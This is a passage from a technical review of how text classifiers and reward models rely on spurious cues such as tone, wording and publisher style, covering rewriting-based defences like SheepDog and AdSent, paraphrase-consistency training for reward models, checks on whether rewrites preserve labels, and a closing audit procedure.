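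The style loss reaches zero only when the angry and calm versions of a post get equal scores. Adding the rewrites as extra labelled examples reduces the effect of tone but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, 95% of posts had the tone that goes with their label. Adding an angry and a calm version of every post would lower that share to 65% and λ from 2.94 to 0.62. An ideal learner would still give the post with 70% content a score of 0.81 if it were angry and 0.56 if it were calm.

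The table gives F1 scores in per cent. The restyled scores are for one of four pairings of a tabloid with a mainstream outlet. SheepDog also beat RoBERTa on the other three.

| Collection | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, original | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop | 74.1 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| LUN | 82.1 | 52.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

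SheepDog did not reduce performance on the original articles, and it raised F1 on LUN by 11 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that LUN's test articles come from publishers absent from the training set, so a publisher's habits do not help classify them. However, they also describe their split of LUN as random, which would normally put the same publishers in both the training and test sets.

Nearly all of SheepDog's gain on restyled articles came from the rewritten training texts. Without them, it scored 76.7%, 71.0% and 53.3% on the three collections, close to plain RoBERTa's scores. Removing the four judgements about content instead lowered its scores by at most 0.8 points.

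Rewording alone helped less than restyling. UDA, one of the baselines, trains BERT to give the same answer for an article and its round-trip translation. In the restyled tests, it scored 77.6% on PolitiFact, 69.7% on GossipCop and 62.2% on LUN. SheepDog, when built on BERT instead of RoBERTa, scored 81.4%, 73.5% and 80.4%. Both methods train the model to answer consistently, so the variety of styles probably accounts for much of the difference.

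The choice of styles mattered most on LUN. SheepDog scored about 86% when all the unreliable-sounding versions were "sensational" and about 77% when they were all "emotionally triggering". Sensational prose may be closer to the tabloid style in the test.

GPT-3.5 generated both the training versions and the test articles, so SheepDog could have benefited from training on GPT-3.5's phrasing. But SheepDog still scored 80.8%, 74.0% and 81.9% when Llama 2 generated the training versions instead. Training on GPT-3.5's phrasing can therefore explain only a small part of the gain.

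Wu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 itself as a detector, using the rewrites as ordinary extra examples with no style loss. This raised its F1 on the restyled tests by about eight points in each collection compared with training on the originals alone, but only to 44.4% on PolitiFact and 42.2% on LUN. The result fits the theory that added copies weaken a shortcut without removing it, although Llama 2 was trained for only one pass through the data.

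### Making every article neutral

The opposite strategy is to train the detector on a single tone. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth first measured how much sentiment affects detection. They had a language model rewrite true articles to sound negative and false ones to sound positive, with instructions to keep the facts. RoBERTa's F1 fell from 81.3% to 59.8% on PolitiFact and from 74.1% to 58.0% on GossipCop. SheepDog lost about half as much, 11.5 and 6.4 points, although its training did not specifically target positive and negative sentiment.

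They then tested Llama 3.1 on four versions of the same articles, without training it on the task. The table shows its F1 in per cent.

| Version of the test articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Positive | 64.2 | 52.3 |
| Negative | 68.9 | 54.3 |
| Neutral | 59.3 | 48.7 |

Neutral articles were the hardest for Llama 3.1 because it tended to classify them as true. It detected 22 of the 45 false PolitiFact articles in their original form, but missed 10 of those 22 after the neutral rewrite, compared with 4 after the positive rewrite and 2 after the negative one.

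Tahmasebi and colleagues' method, AdSent, neutralises both the training articles and every new article, as SMF's neutral rewrite does. It trains the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the neutralised articles to output "real" or "fake", and converts the model's scores for those two words into probabilities.

On neutral test articles, AdSent scored 87.8% on PolitiFact and 78.3% on GossipCop, while SheepDog scored 83.0% and 39.6%. SheepDog's GossipCop score is strange because its training includes neutral versions of true articles, yet it correctly labelled only 7% of the true GossipCop articles after neutralising. It labelled the rest as fake, whereas Llama 3.1 tended to label neutral articles as true.

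The fullest comparison between SheepDog and AdSent is on PolitiFact (F1, %).

| PolitiFact test articles | SheepDog | AdSent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| Neutral | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Restyled after publishers, four sets | 79.9 to 82.4 | 84.4 to 87.7 |

AdSent did better than SheepDog even on the restyled sets, which Wu and colleagues designed to test SheepDog. But PolitiFact has only 90 test articles, so AdSent's lead on each of its restyled sets is four or five articles. AdSent also uses a far larger model than SheepDog's RoBERTa. Tahmasebi and colleagues don't compare AdSent with Llama 3.1 trained on the original articles, so the lead could come from the model rather than from neutral training.

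The separate scores for original and neutral articles make it unclear whether AdSent neutralised every article before classifying it. If it did, the original articles would also have reached the detector in neutral form, so the score of 89.9% may instead describe articles as their publishers wrote them. If so, the detector could still classify ordinary news after training on neutral prose, although the most emotional articles might still cause errors.

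Tahmasebi and colleagues report AdSent's scores on neutral articles but not on positive or negative ones, though a related check suggests that it would handle those. They rewrote articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone, neutralised the rewrites and had the untrained Llama 3.1 classify them. Whichever tone was used in the first rewrite, the model's F1 stayed within about two points of its score on articles neutralised once. This shows that the neutral rewrite gives stable results, though Llama 3.1's accuracy on those articles was still poor.

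AdSent also transferred better than SheepDog to another collection, LUN. After training on PolitiFact, SheepDog scored 66.3% on the original LUN articles and 59.7% on neutral versions. Tahmasebi and colleagues report that AdSent scored higher on both and that its score fell less on the neutral versions. Here too, the detectors differ in size as well as in training.

### Joy, anger and sadness

A detector trained on a few styles may later have to classify texts in others. In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) trained SheepDog on its usual calm and sensational versions of articles, then tested it on articles that GPT-4o had rewritten to express joy, anger, sadness or happiness. GPT-4o had written none of the training versions. The scores are F1 in per cent, averaged over ten training runs.

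| SheepDog tested on | Original | Joy | Anger | Sadness | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 88.7 | 75.7 | 84.2 | 79.6 | 70.2 |
| GossipCop | 75.9 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 76.0 | 74.5 |
| LUN | 92.6 | 85.9 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 87.4 |

Rewriting articles in an angry tone did the least harm in the two collections with political news, perhaps because angry articles are closer than joyful ones to the emotionally triggering versions in SheepDog's training. On PolitiFact, the happiness rewrites lowered F1 by 18.5 points, so training on several styles gives limited protection against a style the model hasn't seen. But the results for joy and happiness, which mean nearly the same thing, differed by 5.5 points, so estimates from 90 articles may be imprecise.

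Scores on GossipCop hardly changed. Guo and colleagues suggest that rewriting changes celebrity news less because it is already emotional. The stable scores make SheepDog's collapse on neutral GossipCop articles in the AdSent experiments seem even more surprising.

In each of these tests, true and false articles all have the same emotion, so SheepDog may still rank them well, as the models did with Matton and colleagues' neutral edits. Moving the threshold for "false" might then recover some of the lost accuracy, but F1 alone can't show how much.

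Guo and colleagues then added background information to SheepDog. They asked GPT-4o for extra information about each original article and gave it to the detector alongside the emotional version. A learned gate controls how much of this information enters the detector's representation of each word. Writing *N* for the representation of the news, *E* for the relevant part of the explanation and *g* for the gate, the combined representation is

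*gE* + (1 − *g*)*N*

The gate sets how much of the news the explanation replaces, from almost none near zero to most of it near one. Another loss brings each explanation closer to its own article than to others.

The gated version had a higher F1 than SheepDog in nine of the twelve emotional tests. The gain was 4.5 points for happiness on PolitiFact and under two points in the other eight. On LUN, adding the explanations without the gate and the additional loss gave lower scores than SheepDog alone in all four emotional tests.

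These gains may not carry over to real use. GPT-4o produced the explanations from the original articles, while someone checking a restyled story may have only the restyled text. The explanations might also have included facts about some of the stories from GPT-4o's training data, which could have helped the detector for reasons unrelated to emotion.

### Many styles or none

SheepDog rewrites each training article twice but classifies new articles without rewriting them. AdSent rewrites every new text before classifying it, which adds computation and introduces errors.

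The methods also fail on different articles. SheepDog should do best on styles close to those in its training, as its results for anger and sensational prose suggest. AdSent doesn't need to know the new style in advance, but it depends on the language model removing all the tone that matters. SMF's neutral rewrite removed only part of the planted sentiment.

The evidence for SheepDog is stronger because Wu and colleagues tested the same RoBERTa model with and without restyled training texts. AdSent scored higher in the direct comparison but lacks such a baseline. Training the same model separately on original articles, articles in several styles and neutral rewrites would show how much each strategy contributes. Until then, training on several styles seems the better first choice, especially where a detector must process many articles.

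### Training reward models to ignore wording

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several answers or to train the language model to produce better ones. If the reward model relies on a spurious cue, the language model can learn to produce that cue instead of improving its answers.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which the model should score the better answer higher. It applies 28 changes that should not affect which answer scores higher, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra punctuation. Some of the changes target a known cue. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, while every wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reverses the cue and could lower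 accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

As a remedy, they trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. Let *r*(*y*) be the model's score for an answer *y*, *r*(*y*′) its score for the paraphrase, and *s* the score that the training data gives the original. The loss is

(*r*(*y*) − *s*)² + α(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))²

with α set to 10. They compared it with ordinary augmentation, in which the paraphrase is a second example with the same target:

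(*r*(*y*) − *s*)² + (*r*(*y*′) − *s*)²

The two losses can rank models differently. Suppose the correct score is 4. One model gives the original 3.5 and the paraphrase 2.5, while another gives both 2.5. The augmentation loss is lower for the first model (2.5 against 4.5). The consistency loss is lower for the second (2.25 against 10.25), although that model scores the original less accurately.

Llama 3 paraphrased the answers in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers in open-ended conversations. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each reward model preferred the better answer, first for the original pairs and then for the paraphrased ones.

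| Part of RewardBench | Standard training | Paraphrases added | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 78.3 | 93.0 / 80.8 | 90.5 / 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 / 54.1 | 67.5 / 54.6 | 66.4 / 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 75.3 | 79.8 / 72.6 | 78.9 / 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 65.9 | 85.2 / 67.0 | 84.9 / 69.1 |

The consistency loss raised accuracy on the changed pairs by three to four points in three parts of the benchmark and lowered it by two in safety. It also lowered accuracy on the original pairs by between 1.7 and 5.7 points. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues emphasise that it roughly halved the drop in accuracy from original to changed pairs in hard chat, from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs. They argue that the original benchmark overstates quality because reward models can overfit to it, which would make the loss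 on original pairs less serious.

Training on paraphrases also helped with other changes. In the chat part, the average drop for changes other than paraphrasing shrank from 15.9 points to 8.3. But the drop for paraphrases barely changed in hard chat and grew slightly in reasoning. The consistency loss may therefore make the reward model less sensitive to small changes in general, rather than teaching it which wordings mean the same thing.

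The more consistent reward model was also more useful for choosing answers. A version of Llama 3, acting as judge, preferred answers chosen with the more consistent model to those chosen with the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama 3 had also written the paraphrases.

In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in robotics. They tested models that watch a recording of a robot and score its progress towards a written goal from 1 to 5. They reworded the goal and counted how often the same recording got a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, this happened with 15% of recordings when the rewording used synonyms and 30% when it replaced a description of an action with a description of its result, or the reverse. Larger models in the same family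 were generally no more consistent.

The training method penalises the variance of the scores across different wordings. For two wordings, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the scores, so the penalty has the same form as the one in reWordBench. With this training, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B gave contradictory scores to 5.7% of recordings in the hardest setting, down from 20.0%. Its average error fell from 1.02 points to 0.37.

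The variance penalty probably accounts for only part of the improvement. The baseline's starting error of about one point is typical of the general-purpose models in the study, which suggests that it was not trained on robot scores. RR-4B, a reward model that was, gave contradictory scores on 8.6% of the same recordings, with an average error of 0.46. The model with the penalty had a contradiction rate about 3 percentage points lower than RR-4B's, compared with 14 points lower than the baseline's, and it was slightly less consistent than RR-4B when the rewording used only synonyms.

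Reward models also should not ignore style when the user has asked for a particular one. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on four answers that differ in style, with a prompt written to suit each answer and two paraphrases of every prompt. A reward model that gave all styles the same score could not choose between the answers. A good one must recognise the requested style however the user words the request. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0 on the benchmark.

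## Checks on whether rewriting keeps the label and removes the cue

An accuracy score can't show why a rewriting method worked or failed. A low score may mean that the cue survived, that the rewriting damaged the content, or that the classifier relied on some other cue. Telling these apart requires examining the rewritten texts and testing how the classifier responds when a single cue changes.

### Does the label survive?

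Wan and colleagues gave three experts 200 pairs of texts and asked whether both texts in each pair described the same fact. Half of the pairs paired an original with its rewrite, and the other half contained unrelated texts. The experts gave the expected answer for 94.0%, 87.0% and 92.5% of the pairs, an average of 91.2%. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.838.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

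kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Here "same" and "different" were each the expected answer half the time, so chance agreement is about 50%. A kappa of 0.838 means that any two experts gave the same answer for about 92% of the pairs. This doesn't mean they were right, because judges also agree when they all overlook the same change.

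The unrelated pairs probably inflate both figures, since it is easy to see that two random posts are about different things. If the experts made all their mistakes on the real pairs, they rejected about 18 of the 100 rewrites on average, and kappa for those pairs alone would be about 0.46. Wan and colleagues don't report results for the real pairs separately.

This check also covered only rewrites that planted cues, not those that removed them. It included rewrites made with SMF's paraphrasing instruction, but none made with its instructions for summaries and neutral rewrites. Two of the cue-planting instructions led to invented details. Texts rewritten to be more convincing sometimes contained them, and texts rewritten as news items contained many. An invented detail can make a true item false even if the main fact is still there.

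Automatic scores take less effort, but they can only catch a rewrite that changes the subject, not one that changes just the decisive word. Wan and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and BERTScore, which compares a language model's representations of them. The rewrites scored far higher than randomly matched texts. However, changing "close" to "cut back" in the Port Ellery post would make the false post true while barely lowering either score.

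Medical notes allow a more precise check, because software can list the diseases, symptoms and medicines that a note mentions. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, compared these lists for 300 hospital notes before and after rewriting. They calculated two rates:

preservation rate = terms in both versions / terms in the original

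hallucination rate = terms only in the rewrite / terms in the original

When Cho and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase notes without changing any medical information, the rewrites lost 49% of the medical terms and added new ones equal to 59% of the original number. Some of these changes were harmless synonyms, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure", so they also matched each term to a concept in a standard medical vocabulary. Counted by concept, additions fell to 29%, but the rewrites had still lost 44% of the original concepts.

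| Rewriting method | Terms kept | Terms added | Concepts kept | Concepts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided rephrasing | 51% | 59% | 56% | 29% |
| Rephrasing by a biomedical language model | 40% | 78% | 43% | 37% |
| Change of writing style only | 47% | 62% | 72% | 38% |
| Synonyms and scientific names | 46% | 47% | 67% | 28% |
| Expert-guided rephrasing | 79% | 33% | 73% | 26% |

The biomedical model did worst, so training on medical text did not make a model more reliable at rewriting it. The general-purpose models were small, with at most three billion parameters, and a larger model would probably lose less. Unguided rephrasing added 75% with the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 59% with the three-billion version.

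The software that finds the terms also makes mistakes, so three nurses read 26 discharge summaries and marked the passages that mattered for predicting whether the patient would die in hospital. Judged by those marks, unguided rephrasing kept 60% of the critical material and added 38%. The nurses agreed more when the task was predicting death (Fleiss' kappa 0.710) than when it was predicting whether a patient would return to hospital (0.437), so even trained readers may disagree about which parts of a text are content.

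Counting terms can miss serious changes too. In one example from Cho and colleagues, a rewrite meant to alter only the doctor's style changed a fever to a high fever. The term "fever" was still there, so the count would show no loss. Dropping the "no" from "no pneumonia" would also leave the count unchanged.

### Telling the rewriter what to keep

Cho and colleagues' remedy is to add a small model, which they call a weak expert, that recognises medical terms. It lists the terms that appear in a note, and they then prompt the general-purpose model to keep every listed term and vary the rest. A program counts the terms again and rejects any rewrite that has lost or added too many.

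The weak expert doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it finds a share *r* of the critical terms, and the rewriting model still alters a listed term with probability ε and an unlisted one with probability *p*. The expected share of altered terms is then

*r*ε + (1 − *r*)*p*

Suppose unguided rewriting alters 49% of the terms. If a weak expert finds 90% of the terms and the rewriting model alters 10% of those it is given, the share altered would fall to about 14%. The formula covers losses but not additions. It also assumes that all the critical content consists of terms, but the guided method dropped one sentence that the nurses had marked as critical, probably because it contained no medical term.

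Guidance raised the preservation rate from 51% to 79%. That comparison is somewhat biased towards the guided method, because the same software listed the terms to keep and counted how many remained. With different counting software, the rate was 43% without guidance and 76% with it, so most of the improvement was real. The extra step added little time, with 300 notes taking 40 minutes instead of 34.

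Cho and colleagues then had GPT-4o assign diagnosis codes to the notes. Its F1 score, averaged over the codes, was 0.187 on the original notes, 0.139 on the unguided rewrites (about a quarter lower) and 0.196 on the guided rewrites. The small gain over the originals may be due to chance, but guidance evidently prevented the drop seen with unguided rewriting.

The damage mattered less when the rewrites only served as extra training data. BERT predicted readmission within 30 days with 72.1% accuracy after training on the originals, 73.6% with unguided rewrites added and 75.7% with guided ones. A Qwen model scored 52.6%, 52.0% and 59.9%. BERT therefore gained slightly from the unguided rewrites, which had lost about half of their medical terms. The label records what happened to the patient, so a careless rewrite does not make it wrong, and the complete originals were still in the training data.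 Some of the gain may also come from the larger training set, because the study has no baseline that repeats the originals. The damage matters more for methods that rewrite texts before classifying them, because the classifier receives only the rewrite.

### Did the cue change?

Wan and colleagues also had people check the planted cues. Three experts read two versions of the same text and said which was more formal, used more complex words, or came from the older or the male author, or that they weren't sure. There were 50 pairs for each cue. Cohen's kappa measured how well each expert's answers agreed with the intended cue.

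The average was 0.902 for formality and word choice, so these cues were easy to see. For age and gender, Wan and colleagues report an average of 0.035, although the six scores they list average only 0.009. Both averages are about what guessing would give, which is consistent with the small effect of these two cues on the detectors. For sentiment, the evidence came from an automatic classifier rather than from people.

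Checking that a rewrite has removed a cue is harder. Wan and colleagues measured how similar the two opposite versions of a text were before and after SMF. They reasoned that removing the cue should make the versions more similar.

| Planted cue | Before SMF | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.622 | 0.643 | 0.723 | 0.663 |
| Formal or informal tone | 0.688 | 0.760 | 0.798 | 0.719 |
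| Simple or complex words | 0.679 | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.698 |
| Author's age | 0.915 | 0.886 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Author's gender | 0.933 | 0.905 | 0.915 | 0.897 |

These scores are a poor guide to whether a shortcut is gone. Summarising made the simple and complex versions most similar, yet DeBERTa did worse on the reversed test for word choice with summaries than with either of the other rewrites. Two summaries can be similar because they omit the same details, while the few words that differ still reveal the cue. For age and gender, rewriting made the versions less similar, presumably because they started out almost identical and each rewrite introduced small differences.

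A more direct check is to train a classifier to recover the cue from the rewritten texts and test it on texts it hasn't seen. If the cue has two equally common values, a score close to 50% means the classifier can't find the cue, while a score of 80% means a classifier trained on the real labels could find it too.

### New cues from the rewriting model

A rewriting model also leaves its own detectable patterns in the text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Word choice distinguished the models, and the patterns persisted even after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the texts. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting detectable differences even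 between models that differ only in their random starting values or the order of their training data.

These marks are harmless if they are equally common in every class. They become a shortcut when one class goes through the rewriting model and the other doesn't, or when different models rewrite different classes. This can happen by accident if a model refuses to rewrite false posts, as Llama 3 often did. If a model rewrites all 500 true posts in a collection but refuses 50 of the 500 false ones, and the researcher keeps those 50 in their original wording, every remaining post in a person's own words is false. A classifier could then learn to label any such post false.

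When Wan and colleagues tied the type of instruction to the label, DeBERTa fell to 11.2%, which directly measures this danger. However, the instruction to write a news item also led to invented details, and two rewrites of the same kind would probably be harder to tell apart.

Sun and colleagues found that a paraphrase still shows which language model wrote the original. This also makes it doubtful that rewriting can erase the style of other sources, such as news agencies. Their texts all came from language models, though, so the evidence for human house styles is indirect.

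### Was it the right cue?

Rewriting that keeps every label and completely removes a cue may still not help if the classifier never used that cue. Before any repair, Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK method tests whether the classifier uses the cue.

GPT-4o generated 625 patterns for natural language inference, each with a rule, and corrected the rules that a second language model flagged as faulty. Ravuru and Srivastava then removed duplicates and rules that still failed, which left 172 patterns. They kept the ten that scored best on a combination of how strongly, how often and how reliably they were associated with a label.

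Running a rule is more reliable than asking a language model whether a cue is present. Qwen3-32B's answers matched those of exact rules 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% when a rule combined several conditions. However, a rule may not test for what its description suggests. For example, the rule for "contradictory absolute terms" applies whenever just one of the two sentences contains a word such as "never" or "nothing", so it detects negation.

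Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o edit the cues out of the texts. They counted a classifier as using a cue only if its probability for the cue's usual label then fell by more than three percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant. The table shows the changes in BERT's probabilities for five of the ten cues.

| Cue | Usual label | Odds ratio | Change in points | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
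|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negative word in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.4 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 | Not shown | Not shown |

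The last row casts doubt on Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that neither model used this cue. Removing it changed BERT's predictions almost as much as removing a negative word did, but the test had only 27 pairs for this rare cue, compared with 421 for negative words. Ravuru and Srivastava calculated that a test this small would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time, so the cue may or may not matter. Stronger evidence that a cue can correlate with the label without a model using it comes from cues such as the one in the fourth row. Removing that cue changed BERT's predictions but left RoBERTa's practically unchanged across 78 pairs.

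The test also depends on the quality of the edits. A graduate-level reviewer read 100 edits that had passed the automatic checks and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the cue. The doubtful cases included a change from "never" to "rarely". The automatic label judge wasn't given the label that the edit was meant to keep, so it couldn't just repeat it. On a separate set of deliberately ambiguous sentence pairs, the judge accepted 73% of the correct labels and rejected 84% of the wrong ones.

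A classifier may use a cue that is not spurious. For toxic comments, removing insults such as "idiot" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect among the ten cues. An insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so rewriting it away could remove content. The 49-point drop from removing words for sexual orientation is easier to object to. These figures are upper limits because the edits removed all the listed cues in a comment together.

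In film reviews, by contrast, the candidate cues were words such as "terrible" and "excellent", which are plainly part of the content. When GPT-4o removed them but kept the reviewer's verdict, BERT's probabilities changed by less than one point on average, presumably because the rest of the review still expressed the verdict.

UNMASK can only find cues that can be written as exact rules, which Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge excludes topic and style. It would therefore probably have missed the tone of the AntiVax tweets and the house style in Verma's corpus.

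### Whether a repair reached the classifier

Ravuru and Srivastava did not train on their edits. Their best repair for toxic comments used the rules to sort the original texts into groups, then retrained BERT's last layer on balanced groups. It reached 71.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 64.8% when the groups were based on the ten words most associated with a label, and 68.2% when UNMASK's statistical checks were added to a word list. The word list consisted of insults, while UNMASK's cues covered six of the eight identities that define the groups. However, the simple word list did better than UNMASK's cues, at 69.3% compared with 66.0%, with a method that trains BERT alongside a model of the cues.

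Because the edits were kept out of training, they could be used for a second test. After the last layer was retrained, removing the verified cues still changed BERT's predictions about 38% as much as before. Less dependence on a cue doesn't guarantee better results. In natural language inference, the same kind of retraining lowered BERT's accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation from 62% to 38%.

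*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) gives another reason to test the classifier as well as the data. It reports that models remained biased even when their training texts were reweighted so that most individual words no longer correlated with a label. After the reweighting, correlations between labels and bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) were stronger.

Single words can be balanced across labels even when pairs of words are not. Suppose the favourable reviews contain "very good" and "not bad" equally often, and the unfavourable ones contain "very bad" and "not good" equally often. Each of the four words appears equally often with both labels, but each pair appears with only one label. Reweighting can create such patterns by accident, because it gives heavy weight to a few unusual texts and thus to any phrases they contain.

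*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* concludes that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in models. The experiment reweighted short texts rather than rewording them, so the conclusion may not hold for rewriting. But it means that a balanced table of cue and label, like the one for tone in AntiVax, can't by itself prove that a shortcut is gone.

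### An audit procedure

These studies support the following checks, in this order.

1. Edit the suspected cue out of a few hundred texts and see whether the classifier's predictions change. If only a few dozen texts contain the cue, treat a negative result as inconclusive. Ravuru and Srivastava spent about $10 on language models for a full round of finding and testing cues.
2. Rewrite every class with the same model and instruction, and count refusals and other failures separately for each label.
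3. Have at least two people compare originals with their rewrites in a random sample from each class. They should note claims that the rewrite dropped, added, strengthened or weakened, and then decide whether the label still fits. Even if they find no wrong label among 100 rewrites, the true rate could be as high as 3%.
4. Where software can recognise the critical terms, count losses and additions in the whole dataset, using different software from any that guided the rewriting.
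5. Train a classifier to recover the cue from the rewritten texts.
6. Repeat the edits from the first step on the newly trained classifier, using texts that it hasn't seen, and measure its accuracy on ordinary texts as well.
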